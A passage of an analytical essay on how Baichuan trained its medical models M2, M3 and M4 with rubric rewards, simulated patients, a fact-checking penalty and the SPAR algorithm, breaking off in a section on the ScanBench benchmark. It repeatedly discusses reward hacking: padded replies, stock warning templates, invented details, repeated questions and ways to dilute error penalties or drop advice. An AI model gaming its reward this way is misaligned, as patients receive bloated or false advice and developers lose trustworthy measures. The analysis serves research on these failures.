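The developers built M2 from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general model from Alibaba. They first continued its training on medical textbooks, drug databases, guidelines and de-identified records, mixed with general and mathematical text. They then trained it to imitate two million worked examples, about a fifth of them medical. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote most of the reasoning in these examples. The medical examples included conversations between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient, so M2 had trained on simulated consultations before reinforcement learning began.

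Reinforcement learning had three stages. The first stage used tasks with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, programming and diagnosis. The developers report clear gains in diagnosis and treatment planning for complex cases, and smaller gains on medical knowledge questions. The second stage used open-ended medical questions, each with a rubric from the generator, and rewarded single replies, much as the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. Only the third stage used the simulated patient.

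Many versions of GRPO subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the starting model. M2's developers also removed this penalty, to avoid limiting the growth of the reward and to save computation. This makes sense if the reward is trustworthy, but the penalty is one of the few things that slow reward hacking when the reward is flawed.

When the developers used one instruction for all criteria, the judge model often misread those with negative weights. Given "recommends an antibiotic without reason", it tended to assess whether the reply was good overall instead of whether it recommended the antibiotic. A good reply could then receive a "yes" and lose points for something it had not done. The developers therefore wrote separate instructions for positive and negative criteria. The judge answers whether the reply is acceptable for positive criteria and whether it is unacceptable for negative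 ones, with a short explanation each time. They say this made the scoring more reliable, but they give no error rates from before or after the change.

### The reward covers one reply at a time

In the last stage, M2 talks with the simulated patient. After each round, the system passes a segment of the dialogue to the rubric generator, which writes criteria for that point in the conversation. M2 then replies to the segment, and the judge scores the reply.

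In the chest-pressure case, the man might say he has pressure in his chest, and the model might ask when it began. If the slice ends after he answers "forty minutes ago", the generator could write criteria such as "asks whether the pain spreads" and "tells him to call an ambulance". Training then makes replies that meet these criteria more likely.

This improves on training with fixed conversations because the policy receives answers to its own questions. If the patient's latest answer contains a red flag, the reward can favour a reply that acts on it. The developers also use short slices because errors accumulate over a simulated dialogue, so a score for a whole consultation would be noisier than a score for one reply.

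However, the method leaves much of the consultation unrewarded. Asking when the pain began was useful because the answer made a heart attack more likely, but the question gets no credit for what it led to. It could earn points only when it was the reply being scored, under criteria written before the answer was known. A clever question and a routine one score the same if both meet the criterion. No reward depends on whether the consultation reached the right diagnosis.

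The reward also doesn't account for the number of questions. A model can score well on every reply by asking one more reasonable question, even if a patient having a heart attack has to wait through ten of them. A criterion that requires the model to call for an ambulance at the third exchange would prevent this, but only if the generator identifies that as the point to stop asking. If the generator writes its criteria from the dialogue alone, it has no information about a blood thinner the patient hasn't mentioned, so it can't specifically reward the question that would reveal it.

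Before training on the slices, the developers removed dialogues in which the simulator repeated itself, the speakers swapped roles or the conversation ran too long. This filtering is sensible when the simulator is noisy, but a consultation can also run too long because the policy, playing the doctor, keeps asking questions. If those dialogues are removed, the policy is never penalized for doing so.

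The developers say they plan to extend training from fragments to complete consultations, so that the model learns to plan across turns. M2 learned to write a good next message to a patient who answers, which is closer to a consultation than HealthBench is but does not amount to learning to conduct a whole one.

### The "cover everything" problem and the length bonus

Rubric training made M2's replies longer. The developers write that replies under this kind of reward tend to "cover everything", which adds redundancy, lengthens the model's reasoning and gives the user more to read. This is unsurprising, since the reward is a weighted total.

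Their remedy was a bonus for short replies:

length bonus = 4 / √(length in tokens)

The bonus is added to the rubric reward, which runs from 0 to 1. A reply of 1,600 tokens gets a bonus of 4/40, or 0.10, and one of 400 tokens gets 4/20, or 0.20. If both earn 0.80 from the rubric, the shorter reply scores 1.00 in total and the longer one 0.90.

Without conditions, this bonus would soon teach the policy to say almost nothing, because a reply of 16 tokens would get a bonus of 1.00, as much as the rubric gives a perfect answer. The developers therefore give the bonus only if the replies to the same prompt are already good as a group and the individual reply scores at or above the group's cutoff score. They test whether the group is good enough by comparing that cutoff with a fixed threshold.

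The report defines the cutoff inconsistently. In the text it is the 80th percentile of the group's scores, which only about the best fifth of the replies reach, but in the formula it is the 0.2 quantile, which about four fifths reach. In the chest-pressure example, the five replies had rubric rewards of 1.00, 0.76, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.22, so the 80th percentile is about 0.81 and the 0.2 quantile about 0.41. With an invented threshold of 0.6, the text's version gives the bonus only to the complete reply, while the formula's version gives it to none of them, because 0.41 is below the threshold. When nearly every reply in a group is good, the formula's version gives the bonus to most of them, and so to more replies than the text's version does. The developers may well have used the formula, since they also say that a reply has to be in the "top 80th percentile", which could mean the best 80%.

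Under either reading, the bonus rewards trimming a short reply more than trimming a long one, which has more to cut. Removing 100 tokens raises the bonus by about 0.03 for a 400-token reply but by 0.003, roughly a tenth as much, for a 1,600-token reply.

For a short reply, the bonus could offset the reward for useful advice. Cutting a 60-token safety-netting sentence from a 400-token reply raises the bonus by 0.017. In the small chest-pressure rubric, that sentence is worth 3/37, or 0.08, so cutting it lowers the total reward. In a rubric of 30 items with an average weight of 6, the same criterion is worth only 3/180, or 0.017, so cutting it leaves the total about the same. These figures are calculated from the formula, and nobody has shown that M2 dropped such advice.

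The developers report that the bonus shortened replies while performance kept rising. This is a good sign, since longer replies tend to score higher on HealthBench. However, they measured this on a random subset of HealthBench, so they were tracking scores on part of the test while they designed the training. The bonus also did not fully fix verbosity, which *Baichuan-M3* still lists among the forms of reward hacking that M2's method encouraged.

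### Results on HealthBench

Baichuan gives these scores on the page from which users download the model. They are raw scores, from before OpenAI introduced its length adjustment.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 34.7 | 91.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 55.2 | 25.9 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6 | 22.6 | 91.5 |
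| Kimi-K2 | 43.0 | 10.7 | 90.9 |

M2 was the best open model on the full test and on HealthBench Hard, although several of its rivals are much larger. The developers report that it also beat two closed models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both. GPT-5 scored much higher than M2 on HealthBench Hard, at 46.2.

M2 leads Kimi-K2 by 17 points on the full test but by only 0.6 on the consensus criteria, where it ties with DeepSeek-R1, the model whose reasoning it learned to imitate. This is partly because scores near 91 leave less room for differences. Even so, nearly all of M2's lead comes from the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, where a fuller reply can earn more points.

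The published results do not include M2's score from just before the rubric stage, so they do not show whether its consensus score rose or fell during that training. The smaller model's consensus score fell during rubric training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

M2 scored 74.6 on the emergency referrals theme and 55.8 on context seeking, and the developers report that it ranked first on both. The 74.6 is the average percentage of points M2 earned in the emergency conversations. Many of those points are for things other than the referral, so the score is not the percentage of emergencies in which M2 made the right decision. On context seeking, M2 seems to have been better than its rivals at noticing a missing fact, but it still missed many of the available points.

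The developers also print one full reply, which shows the kind of answer that can earn high marks for completeness. A trainee in obstetrics asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 to 20 units. M2 recommends 18. It then discusses insulin pumps, ketone tests, screening for preeclampsia and a visit to the anaesthetist to plan the delivery, and drafts a note for the patient's file. Some of this could help a trainee, but much of it has little to do with the question about the dose.

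They compare it with a reply from gpt-oss-120b, which they say failed to consider risks such as hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). But the printed reply opens with advice to the trainee to watch closely for hypoglycaemia, and later explains how to treat it and when to reduce the dose. It recommends 18 to 20 units, which roughly agrees with M2's recommendation. The replies differ in emphasis and breadth, but the example doesn't support the claim that only M2's reply addressed the danger.

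*Baichuan-M3* later reported that 5.73% of the claims in M2's HealthBench replies were refuted, meaning that a fact checker found them contradicted by the evidence. HealthBench itself detects such an error only if one of its criteria covers it.

### What the hospital cases can show

The developers also compared M2 with gpt-oss-120b on 57 difficult cases from leading Chinese hospitals. All came from meetings where specialists from several departments discuss one patient. The case descriptions averaged 3,000 Chinese characters. The cases had no agreed correct answer, so medical experts compared the models' reasoning.

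| Dimension | Evaluations that preferred M2 |
|---|---|
| Communication | 67% |
| Examination | 45% |
| Diagnosis | 43% |
| Treatment | 37% |
| Safety | 34% |

M2 won 34% of the safety comparisons, in which the experts could also call a tie. The developers say that M2 kept an edge on every dimension. If so, gpt-oss-120b won fewer than 34%, and about a third or more were ties.

With only 57 cases, an edge like this could amount to just a few cases. If each case produced one verdict, 34% is about 19 cases. A result of 19 wins, 15 losses and 23 ties would fit the developers' description and could easily occur by chance. The communication result is much stronger evidence of a difference, because M2 won about 38 cases. Even if it lost all the others, a 38 to 19 split would be unlikely between two equally good models.

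So the comparison gives fairly good evidence that Chinese experts found M2's replies easier to read, but little evidence that they found them safer. The developers attribute the communication result to readability, structure and conciseness, which is consistent with the bonus for short replies in M2's training. They also attribute part of M2's overall advantage to its closer match with Chinese guidelines. That benefits doctors in China, but it probably comes more from the training texts than from the simulator or the rubrics.

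Preference rates are also relative, so an expert's choice of the safer of two dangerous plans counts the same as a choice of the better of two good ones. The models received complete case files, so the comparison did not test history-taking.

### The missing experiment

None of these results shows what the simulated patient contributed, because the developers report no experiment comparing M2 with a version trained without the simulator. The appendices contain only the judge's instructions and the two insulin replies. M2's HealthBench scores could come almost entirely from the stage that rewarded single replies, which is the format HealthBench tests.

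The developers come close to acknowledging this in their limitations section, where they write that M2 focuses mainly on diagnosis and treatment and that they still have to improve how they measure and train its skill at questioning patients. No direct measurement therefore supports the claim that the simulator significantly improved history-taking.

A useful experiment would compare M2 before and after the last stage of training, in full consultations with patients played by a different simulator or by actors. It would measure how many important facts each version uncovered, how many questions it needed and how soon it sent urgent cases to hospital. This would show only the effect of the last stage, because the earlier imitation training already included simulated consultations. To measure the whole effect of simulated patients, the developers would have to remove them from both stages.

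## Baichuan-M3: its makers' account of reward hacking, and their repairs

In February 2026, five months after the M2 report, Baichuan's developers published *Baichuan-M3*, the report on M2's successor. It describes M2's training method as "highly susceptible" to reward hacking and lists three symptoms: passive verbosity, defensive templates and invented details. In the chest-pressure case, passive verbosity might be a paragraph on diet for a man who needs an ambulance. A defensive template might be a stock list of warning signs that the model adds to every reply, and an invented detail might be a precise but made-up figure for his risk of dying.

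M3 has 235 billion parameters and M2 has 32 billion, so simply comparing them can't show what the repairs achieved. The developers first trained separate specialist models, including one for consultations and one for health advice, and merged them later. They repaired the criteria and added a fact checker for the advice specialist. They also gave the consultation specialist a different kind of simulated patient and used a new way of penalising its individual questions.

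### Were the criteria too predictable?

The developers attribute the reward hacking to the way M2's system wrote its rubrics. The system based each rubric only on the question, so the rubric stayed the same whatever the policy replied. The policy is never shown the rubric, but after many thousands of rewards it can learn what rubrics usually contain. If most rubrics about a symptom give points for warning signs, a memorised list of warning signs will earn those points.

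This explains the templates well, but it doesn't fully explain the length of the replies. When it is hard to predict which facts will earn points, a policy scores best by including as many as possible. Less predictable criteria could therefore make replies longer if the new criteria also reward including more facts.

Another explanation is that rubrics mostly reward adding content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) reports that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed went to criteria that a reply meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a statement is true or whether the reply avoids something.

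The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical prompts with GRPO and a strong judge model. Three leading models then compared its replies with those of the untrained model. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

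Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, that they trained each configuration only once, and that all their judges are language models. Still, the pattern closely resembles the symptoms Baichuan's developers describe, and it comes from a different team, model and set of rubrics.

Similar problems appear when the reward comes from checking a diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case, or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. The correct answer varied from case to case and was hard to predict, but the models earned reward because the grader accepted answers it should have rejected.

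Predictability probably did contribute to M2's problems, but the lack of penalties seems at least as important. The developers' first repair helps with both.

### Criteria written from the model's own replies

M3's rubrics for health advice have two parts. The core rubrics, written from the question alone, set the general direction and cover basic safety. The dynamic rubrics, based on the question and the model's earlier replies, target faults that appear during training.

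The process starts with replies that score highly but have a hidden defect. A language model, which the developers call the rubric mining agent, looks for a pattern in these replies and drafts criteria that penalize it. Clinicians then check that each draft clearly separates replies that meet it from those that don't, and that it respects principles such as putting safety first. An approved criterion joins the rubrics only if replies from the model being trained violate it often. The system retires the criterion once violations fall to almost zero over several passes through the training data.

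Suppose the model has begun to end every reply with the same list of warning signs. The agent might draft the criterion "lists warning signs unrelated to the complaint", with a negative weight. If 40% of current replies do this, the criterion goes into use, and those replies lose points for a list that used to earn them. In M2, clinicians had no input once training had started. M3 improves on this by having them review criteria while the policy is still changing.

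The retirement rule makes sense because GRPO gets no signal from a penalty that no reply in the group incurs. But once a criterion is retired, a reply that repeats the old fault loses no points. The rule therefore works best if the system keeps checking for faults it has already fixed, so that it can restore their criteria.

Admitting criteria by how often a failure occurs is a bigger concern for emergencies. A failure to call an ambulance in one reply out of 200 might not qualify, although it matters far more than an irritating template that easily qualifies because it appears in 40% of replies. The core set may cover the ambulance failure, but points from other criteria can still outweigh a core criterion. A clinician can't correct the omission during review if the mining agent never drafts the criterion.

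The report has no experiment that removes only the dynamic criteria, so nobody outside the company can tell how much these criteria reduced verbosity or the use of templates. Those are the two symptoms of reward hacking they are best suited to address.

### Splitting a reply into claims

To catch invented details, the developers added a fact checker. It first divides a reply into atomic claims, each stating one fact that a reader can check without the surrounding text. For example, it might split "aspirin thins the blood, so people with ulcers should avoid it" into one claim about aspirin's effect and another about people with ulcers. It drops duplicates and statements too vague to check.

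GPT-5 found claims well but too slowly for training, so the developers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The small model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% for a model of the same size without this training. A version four times as large found 73.0%. The 27.2% of claims that the small model missed never reach the next step, so the policy receives no penalty for any false statements among them.

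A search agent then looks for evidence on each claim in sources such as clinical guidelines, searching until it judges the evidence sufficient, and labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The appendix compares the small extractor with GPT-5, but the report doesn't give the agent's error rate against physicians, which matters more for the reward.

One round of training can produce thousands of claims, and searching for evidence on each one would be impractical. Replies to the same question repeat many of the same facts, so the system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with identical wording or similar meaning. It identifies similar claims by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The share of claims with a stored verdict rose from below 40% to around 80% during training, and outside searches fell by about 85%.

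The developers acknowledge that when the system matches claims by meaning, two claims that differ only in a dose can look equivalent. In an invented example, the cache lists "give a child 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram" as supported. If a reply says 50 mg per kilogram, the system could reuse that verdict and accept a dangerous dose.

They say a later step, which they call signal denoising, deals with such errors. It isn't obvious how, because that step also groups claims by the similarity of their embeddings and could just as easily put the two doses in one group. Comparing the numbers and units in two claims before reusing a verdict would be a more direct safeguard.

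### Why counting errors as a share invites padding

The obvious way to discourage invented details is to penalize a reply by the share of its claims that are false. If 2 of a reply's 10 claims are false, the policy can halve the penalty by correcting one of them, or by leaving both and adding ten true claims. Adding true claims is easier and also tends to earn rubric points, so the penalty would encourage verbosity.

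A harsh penalty can also make the policy too cautious. Replies that claim almost nothing are the least likely to be penalized, so the policy may give shorter, vaguer replies and stop attempting difficult reasoning. The developers call this penalty-induced conservatism.

Their denoising step merges claims that mean the same thing and counts each group once. It then weights each remaining claim:

factual penalty = (sum of the weights of refuted and uncertain claims) / (sum of the weights of all claims)

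The weight of a claim is its highest similarity to any sentence in the reply. The developers say this penalizes an error in the main diagnosis more heavily than one in a side remark, and keeps padding from diluting the rate.

With merging, the policy can't lower the rate by restating its eight true claims in other words. The restatements fall into the existing groups, so the rate stays at 20%. But if the policy adds ten different true facts, such as "water is good for you" and "smoking harms the heart", each forms its own group and counts in the denominator. With equal weights, the rate still drops to 10%.

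The weights don't clearly solve this, because they measure how closely a claim matches a sentence, not how much it matters medically. "Smoking harms the heart", written as its own sentence, matches its claim almost perfectly and gets nearly full weight. A false dose in a long sentence with four other facts would probably match less closely and count for less. The formula seems to reward putting simple truths in short sentences at least as much as getting the diagnosis right.

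The penalty is also the same for uncertain claims as for refuted ones. This discourages unsupported claims, but it penalizes correct advice as heavily as a falsehood when that advice is unusual and hard to find in guidelines.

A more direct approach is to penalize content the patient doesn't need. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), by researchers at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University, combines rubric coverage with a precision score, which requires each part of a reply to be both necessary and factually correct. True but useless sentences then lower the score instead of diluting the errors. The trained model beat the original in 74.1% of comparisons on HealthBench, while a model trained for coverage alone won 22.1%. Coverage stayed similar and replies became shorter. However, the method uses the rubric to determine what is necessary, so it could discourage a good warning that the rubric's author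 forgot.

### The gate on the factual penalty

To avoid overcautious replies, M3's developers apply the factual penalty fully only when a reply already has a high rubric score. They multiply it by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (rubric score − 0.85) / 0.20))

total reward = rubric score − gate × factual penalty

The gate is about 0.007 at a rubric score of 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85, and 0.993 at 0.95. The developers chose this range after looking at the policy's scores during training. They want the policy to learn to reason about a case before the factual penalty limits what it tries.

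The table applies their formula to replies with different shares of penalised claims.

| Rubric score | Gate | Total reward, 5% of claims penalised | Total reward, 20% of claims penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.800 |

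At a rubric score of 0.75, a reply loses only 0.001 when its number of false claims quadruples. The thorough reply to the man with chest pressure scored 0.76, though it never mentioned an ambulance. It would lose less than 0.006 if half its claims were false.

This order of learning is defensible, since a model that avoids false claims by making no claims is no use to a patient. But rubric scores are low on hard cases as well as early in training. The policy may never score above 0.75 on a confusing mixture of illnesses, in which case training puts almost no pressure on it to be truthful about the cases where it is most likely to guess. The report gives only a single rate of false claims for all conversations, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

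The gate has another side effect when replies contain many errors. With 20% of claims penalised, a reply that scores 0.80 on the rubric gets a higher total than one that scores 0.90. The policy could therefore raise its total by leaving out good advice, such as when to seek help, because the lower rubric score weakens the penalty for its false claims. Based on the formula, this reversal begins when more than 8% of claims are penalised.

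That share is realistic, since 8.3% of the claims in M3's HealthBench replies were refuted or uncertain without the factual reward. Many replies were therefore probably above the threshold when factual training began. Correcting the errors still earns a higher total reward than dropping advice. In the table, cutting penalised claims from 20% to 5% at a rubric score of 0.90 raises the total from 0.715 to 0.854. The reversal does harm only where dropping advice is easier for the policy to learn than accuracy. A gate that depended on training time instead of the reply's own score would avoid the reversal.

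### What the factual reward changed

The developers tested the result on HealthBench replies. The last column below shows their combined rate of false claims, which counts a refuted claim as one and an uncertain claim as half.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
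| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The factual reward cut refuted claims almost in half, which in a reply with 40 claims would be a drop from about two to about one. The HealthBench score nevertheless fell by 1.1 points. A benchmark that detected false medical statements well should have scored the more accurate version higher. HealthBench scored it slightly lower because its criteria mostly check whether a reply contains what physicians wanted to see.

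This is the clearest evidence in the report that criteria can reward answers for looking thorough. It is also more useful than the comparison with M2, because the two versions of M3 differ mainly in the factual reward. M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, up from the 34.7 that Baichuan published for M2, but the gain could come from the larger model, the new criteria, the consultation training or longer replies. The developers credit consultation training for M3's gains in context seeking but don't test its effect separately.

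M3 leads GPT-5.2-High in factual accuracy only when uncertain claims are counted along with refuted ones. GPT-5.2-High made slightly fewer refuted claims, but M3 made fewer claims that the checker couldn't settle.

The appendix shows how the trade-off developed during training. With no factual reward, the HealthBench score climbed to about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rate of false claims rose to 8%. With a constant penalty and no gate, false claims fell but the HealthBench score dropped sharply. The developers' method brought false claims down to about 3.5% and kept the score near 0.665, which they describe as close to where the unconstrained run started. So the method mostly made the model more truthful and added little to its HealthBench score. Because the developers changed the claim weighting and the gate together, we can't tell from this experiment whether the gate was necessary.

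All these rates come from nearly the same fact checker that supplied the training reward. For the test, the developers used GPT-5 to extract the claims and ran new searches instead of using stored verdicts. These changes remove some errors. But if the search agent tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, training will have taught M3 to make such claims, and the test will count them as correct.

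Mahmoud and colleagues showed how large this effect can be for rubric judges. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, three outside judges unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly gained points early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge supplying the reward, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Baichuan's figures may be accurate if its checker is good, but a different checker or a panel of physicians should confirm them.

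The test also measures errors as a share of all claims, without the merging and weighting used in training, so a model can lower its error rate through the padding that the developers warn about. If M3 makes more true statements per reply than its rivals, its error rate will be lower even if it makes just as many false ones. The report doesn't give the number of refuted claims per reply, which would show whether this happened.

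The developers also used knowledge probes, which compare a claim in a reply with what the model appears to represent as true. After factual training, 44.9% of refuted claims matched the model's own mistaken knowledge, a higher share than before. The developers call these honest errors and conclude that they make up most of the remaining false claims. However, more than half of those claims still conflict, at least partly, with what the model represents as true, so there is room for this kind of training to improve.

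### Penalising one question instead of the whole conversation

The consultation specialist had a different problem. Longer interviews uncover more facts, so a policy rewarded for uncovering facts learns to keep asking questions, including ones the patient has already answered. M3's developers report in their appendix that when they trained with GRPO and a single reward for the whole consultation, the rubric score rose steadily, and so did the number of repeated questions.

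The makers tried subtracting a penalty for repetition from the whole consultation's reward. Repetition fell, but the questions no longer followed logically from one another. This is unsurprising, because the penalty also made every good question in that consultation less likely.

Their solution is an algorithm called SPAR, for Step-Penalized Advantage with Relative baseline. A step is one exchange between patient and doctor. The system first scores the whole consultation against clinical criteria. A separate model then checks each step for faults, such as safety risks. The system multiplies the reward for a faulty step by about 0.1 if the fault is severe, such as repetition, or by about 0.9 if it is mild, such as stiff phrasing. If a step has several faults, only the lowest factor applies.

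The push on each step is:

push = (factor × reward of the whole consultation − average reward) / spread of the rewards

The average and standard deviation come from the group's rewards before any penalty. For example, if three consultations with the same patient earn 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.082.

| Reward of the consultation | Step without a fault | Mild fault (factor 0.9) | Severe fault (factor 0.1) |
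|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.22 | −1.96 | −7.8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.86 | −7.7 |
| 0.8 | +1.22 | +0.24 | −7.6 |

A repeated question in the best consultation gets −7.6, while the good questions around it keep their +1.22. The stiffly phrased question still gets a small positive value, so training favours it, but less than the others.

Leaving the penalties out of the average matters most when every consultation has the same fault. If all three repeat a question, the penalised rewards for those steps are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. If these rewards were compared with their own average, the repeated question in the best consultation would score +1.22, and training would encourage it. It scores −7.6 because the average used is the one without penalties.

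Mild faults matter more as training goes on. Once the three consultations score 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the spread is only 0.016, and a stiff phrase in the best one gets −3.8 instead of +0.24. The developers see this as a natural curriculum, in which the policy fixes serious faults first and style later. But late in training, one awkward phrase also weighs about three times as much as the difference between the best consultation and the average one. That seems too much if the best consultation found a red flag.

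In the appendix, SPAR reduced repetition and kept the questions in a logical order. GPT-5 scored both qualities from the transcripts, without clinicians. The ablation convincingly shows that penalizing single steps works better than penalizing the whole conversation, but it doesn't measure whether the policy sent urgent patients to hospital sooner.

SPAR penalises bad questions but doesn't reward important questions more than merely acceptable ones. Asking the man with chest pressure whether the pain spreads may determine the diagnosis, yet it gets the same +1.22 as a faultless question about his job. A new but useless question also goes unpenalised unless the step checker counts it as a violation. The policy no longer gains by repeating questions, but it can still gain by asking about everything once. M3 later scored higher than both rival models and doctors on ScanBench, Baichuan's own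 history-taking checklist, where wide coverage is an advantage.

### Training by stages

M2's system scored one reply at a time. For M3, the developers divided the consultation into four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, and giving a final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and each later stage starts from the text of the earlier ones.

This comes closer to rewarding a whole consultation. The first stage's score covers the complete interview, so the policy can be rewarded for an opening question that made a later one possible. The reward for the final diagnosis still doesn't apply to the questions that led to it, because training optimises each stage separately.

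A consultation moves to the next stage only if its score passes a threshold. The developers discard the rest to keep early mistakes from spoiling later training. But the policy then practises diagnosis mainly after good interviews, while real doctors often have to decide after a bad one, when the patient is confused or in too much pain to talk. The right decision may then be to say that the history is inadequate and send the patient to hospital, and the discarded consultations would have been good practice for that.

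### A patient who waits to be asked

M3's simulated patients are passive and only answer the doctor model's questions, which makes training runs easier to reproduce than with M2's talkative patients. In 75% of the consultations, the doctor model starts from scratch and has to draw out the whole history.

The other 25% begin in the middle, with prewritten dialogue that includes a question from the patient, often an anxious one about how serious the illness is or how to treat it. The question comes only at the end in half of these, and in the middle of an exchange in the rest. The policy has to answer and then go back to taking the history. Only the doctor model receives the prewritten dialogue, because the simulator tended to copy its style and stop being passive.

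This resolves M2's conflict between giving the patient a realistic personality and having him withhold facts, mostly by dropping the personality. That is a reasonable trade for teaching the doctor model to ask questions, because the patient reveals only what it asks about. The interruptions restore some of the pressure of a real consultation, but the emotion vanishes unnaturally fast. A man might ask in terror whether he is dying, then be calm and cooperative for the rest of the interview once he has an answer. The simulator also has no record of what he said before, so he can't respond properly if the doctor model refers back to his fear.

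The policy gets little practice at some skills with such patients, because they don't ask repeatedly for antibiotics, digress, or mention the crucial symptom only as they are leaving. They also don't give up on a long interview, so the only penalty for asking many questions is whatever the reward subtracts.

Passive patients may also make SPAR's penalty for repetition too strict. A simulated patient with a fixed script gives the same answer each time, so asking again is useless. But a real patient may deny having chest pain, then mention "a sort of tightness" when the doctor rephrases the question. If the step checker treats the second question as a repetition, it gives a useful habit nearly the largest penalty in the system. Simulated patients who sometimes change their answers would let the policy learn when to ask again.

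### Merging the specialists

After training the specialists, the developers had a single student model imitate their replies. At this stage, training changed the student only where it gave a word a lower probability than the specialist did. According to the appendix, the student scored 38.5 on HealthBench Hard with this rule and 33.2 with ordinary imitation. Its history-taking score was almost the same with either method. The student then practised on mixed tasks, guided by both the rewards and the specialists.

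The merger makes it harder to say what protects a patient in a long consultation. According to the report, fact checking belongs to the training for health advice, and the published rates of false claims come from single HealthBench replies. M3 might also be more accurate in a conversation of twenty exchanges, but the developers don't measure false claims there. A false reassurance in the third exchange could do more harm than one in a long written answer, because the patient may stop describing the symptom.

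### Baichuan-M4

Baichuan and researchers at Tsinghua University released the next model in June 2026. *Baichuan-M4* (2026) describes a system for following patients over time under a physician's supervision. The system keeps a long-term record of each patient, searches medical literature, and reads X-rays and laboratory reports. Its training method, SPAR++, addresses two of SPAR's weaknesses.

SPAR++ rewards important parts of a consultation, including sufficient history-taking, timely recognition of risk and proper use of tools. It can therefore reward a good question, whereas SPAR could only penalise a bad one. SPAR++ also rewards shorter consultations, but only after medical quality passes a threshold, so that the policy can't gain by skipping important history. This is the first reward in the M series that directly discourages long interviews. The developers give neither a formula nor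 the threshold. If "quality" means covering a long checklist, the policy still has to ask nearly everything before it is rewarded for a shorter consultation.

In the skin-disease part of the system, a diagnosis earns no reward unless the model has gathered a complete chain of evidence for it, which is close to the veto discussed earlier. The developers don't describe a similar rule for emergencies, where a veto would do the most good.

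Baichuan claims strong results for M4. *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026), a news article based on the company's own WeChat account, reports a HealthBench score of 68.6 and a false-claim rate of 3.3%, against 3.8% for GPT-5.5, 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the rate uses the same formula as before, M4 has improved on M3's 3.5% by only 0.2 points, so most of the progress came with M3.

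M4's developers report a lead of 15.9 points on HealthBench Hard over GPT-5.5, the next best model. If these are raw scores, reply length could explain much of the lead. Under OpenAI's length adjustment, it would disappear if M4's replies were about 2,000 characters longer than GPT-5.5's. Differences of that size occur, as with KMed-31B. The developers cut M4's hidden reasoning to a sixth of its former length but deliberately left the reply to the patient uncompressed.

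*Baichuan-M4* contains no ablations, so readers can't tell from it whether SPAR++ improved on SPAR. Anyone can download and test M3, but the report doesn't link to a public copy of M4. The developers warn that M4 may miss urgent conditions, or give them too much or too little priority, and that nobody should rely on it alone for emergency triage.

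## ScanBench: a history-taking checklist on which doctors score below the model

*Baichuan-M3* tests M3's history-taking on ScanBench, a benchmark that Baichuan modelled on the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). In an OSCE, examiners mark medical students as they go through a series of staged consultations, called stations. M3 scored higher than every other model in the comparison and higher than experienced hospital doctors. It may have outscored the doctors because it asks about dangers that busy doctors skip, or because the checklist gives points for questions that a good doctor leaves out on purpose.

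### Three stations and 8,857 checklist items

ScanBench has 303 cases from 12 departments, including 111 from general practice and only two from geriatrics. Each case has three stations: an interview, a choice of tests and a final diagnosis.

In the interview, the model questions a "standardized patient". In medical schools this is a person, often an actor, who has learned a case, but in a test of this size it is presumably a language model. Each case has a checklist of 20 to 35 things to ask about, averaging 29. Of the 8,857 items across all cases, 55.8% concern the present illness, such as when the pain began. Another 19.6% concern past illnesses, 14.6% the patient's habits and social circumstances, and the rest family history or pregnancy and gynaecological history. The developers class 51.3% of the items as critical for reaching the diagnosis or ruling out a danger, and the others as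 supplementary. GPT-4.1 reads the interview and checks which items the model covered.

The "Scan" in ScanBench stands for four aspects of the interview, which the developers also score separately: safety (asking about dangers), clarity (pinning down the symptoms), association (following up possibilities the patient hasn't mentioned) and norms (keeping to a standard structure).

At the second station, the model lists possible diagnoses and picks tests from 38 categories, from routine blood counts to bone marrow biopsy. The third station compares its final diagnosis with the correct one in ICD-10, an international classification that arranges diseases in a tree. The model earns credit for an exact match and loses points for a diagnosis on the wrong branch.

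### What M3 and the doctors scored

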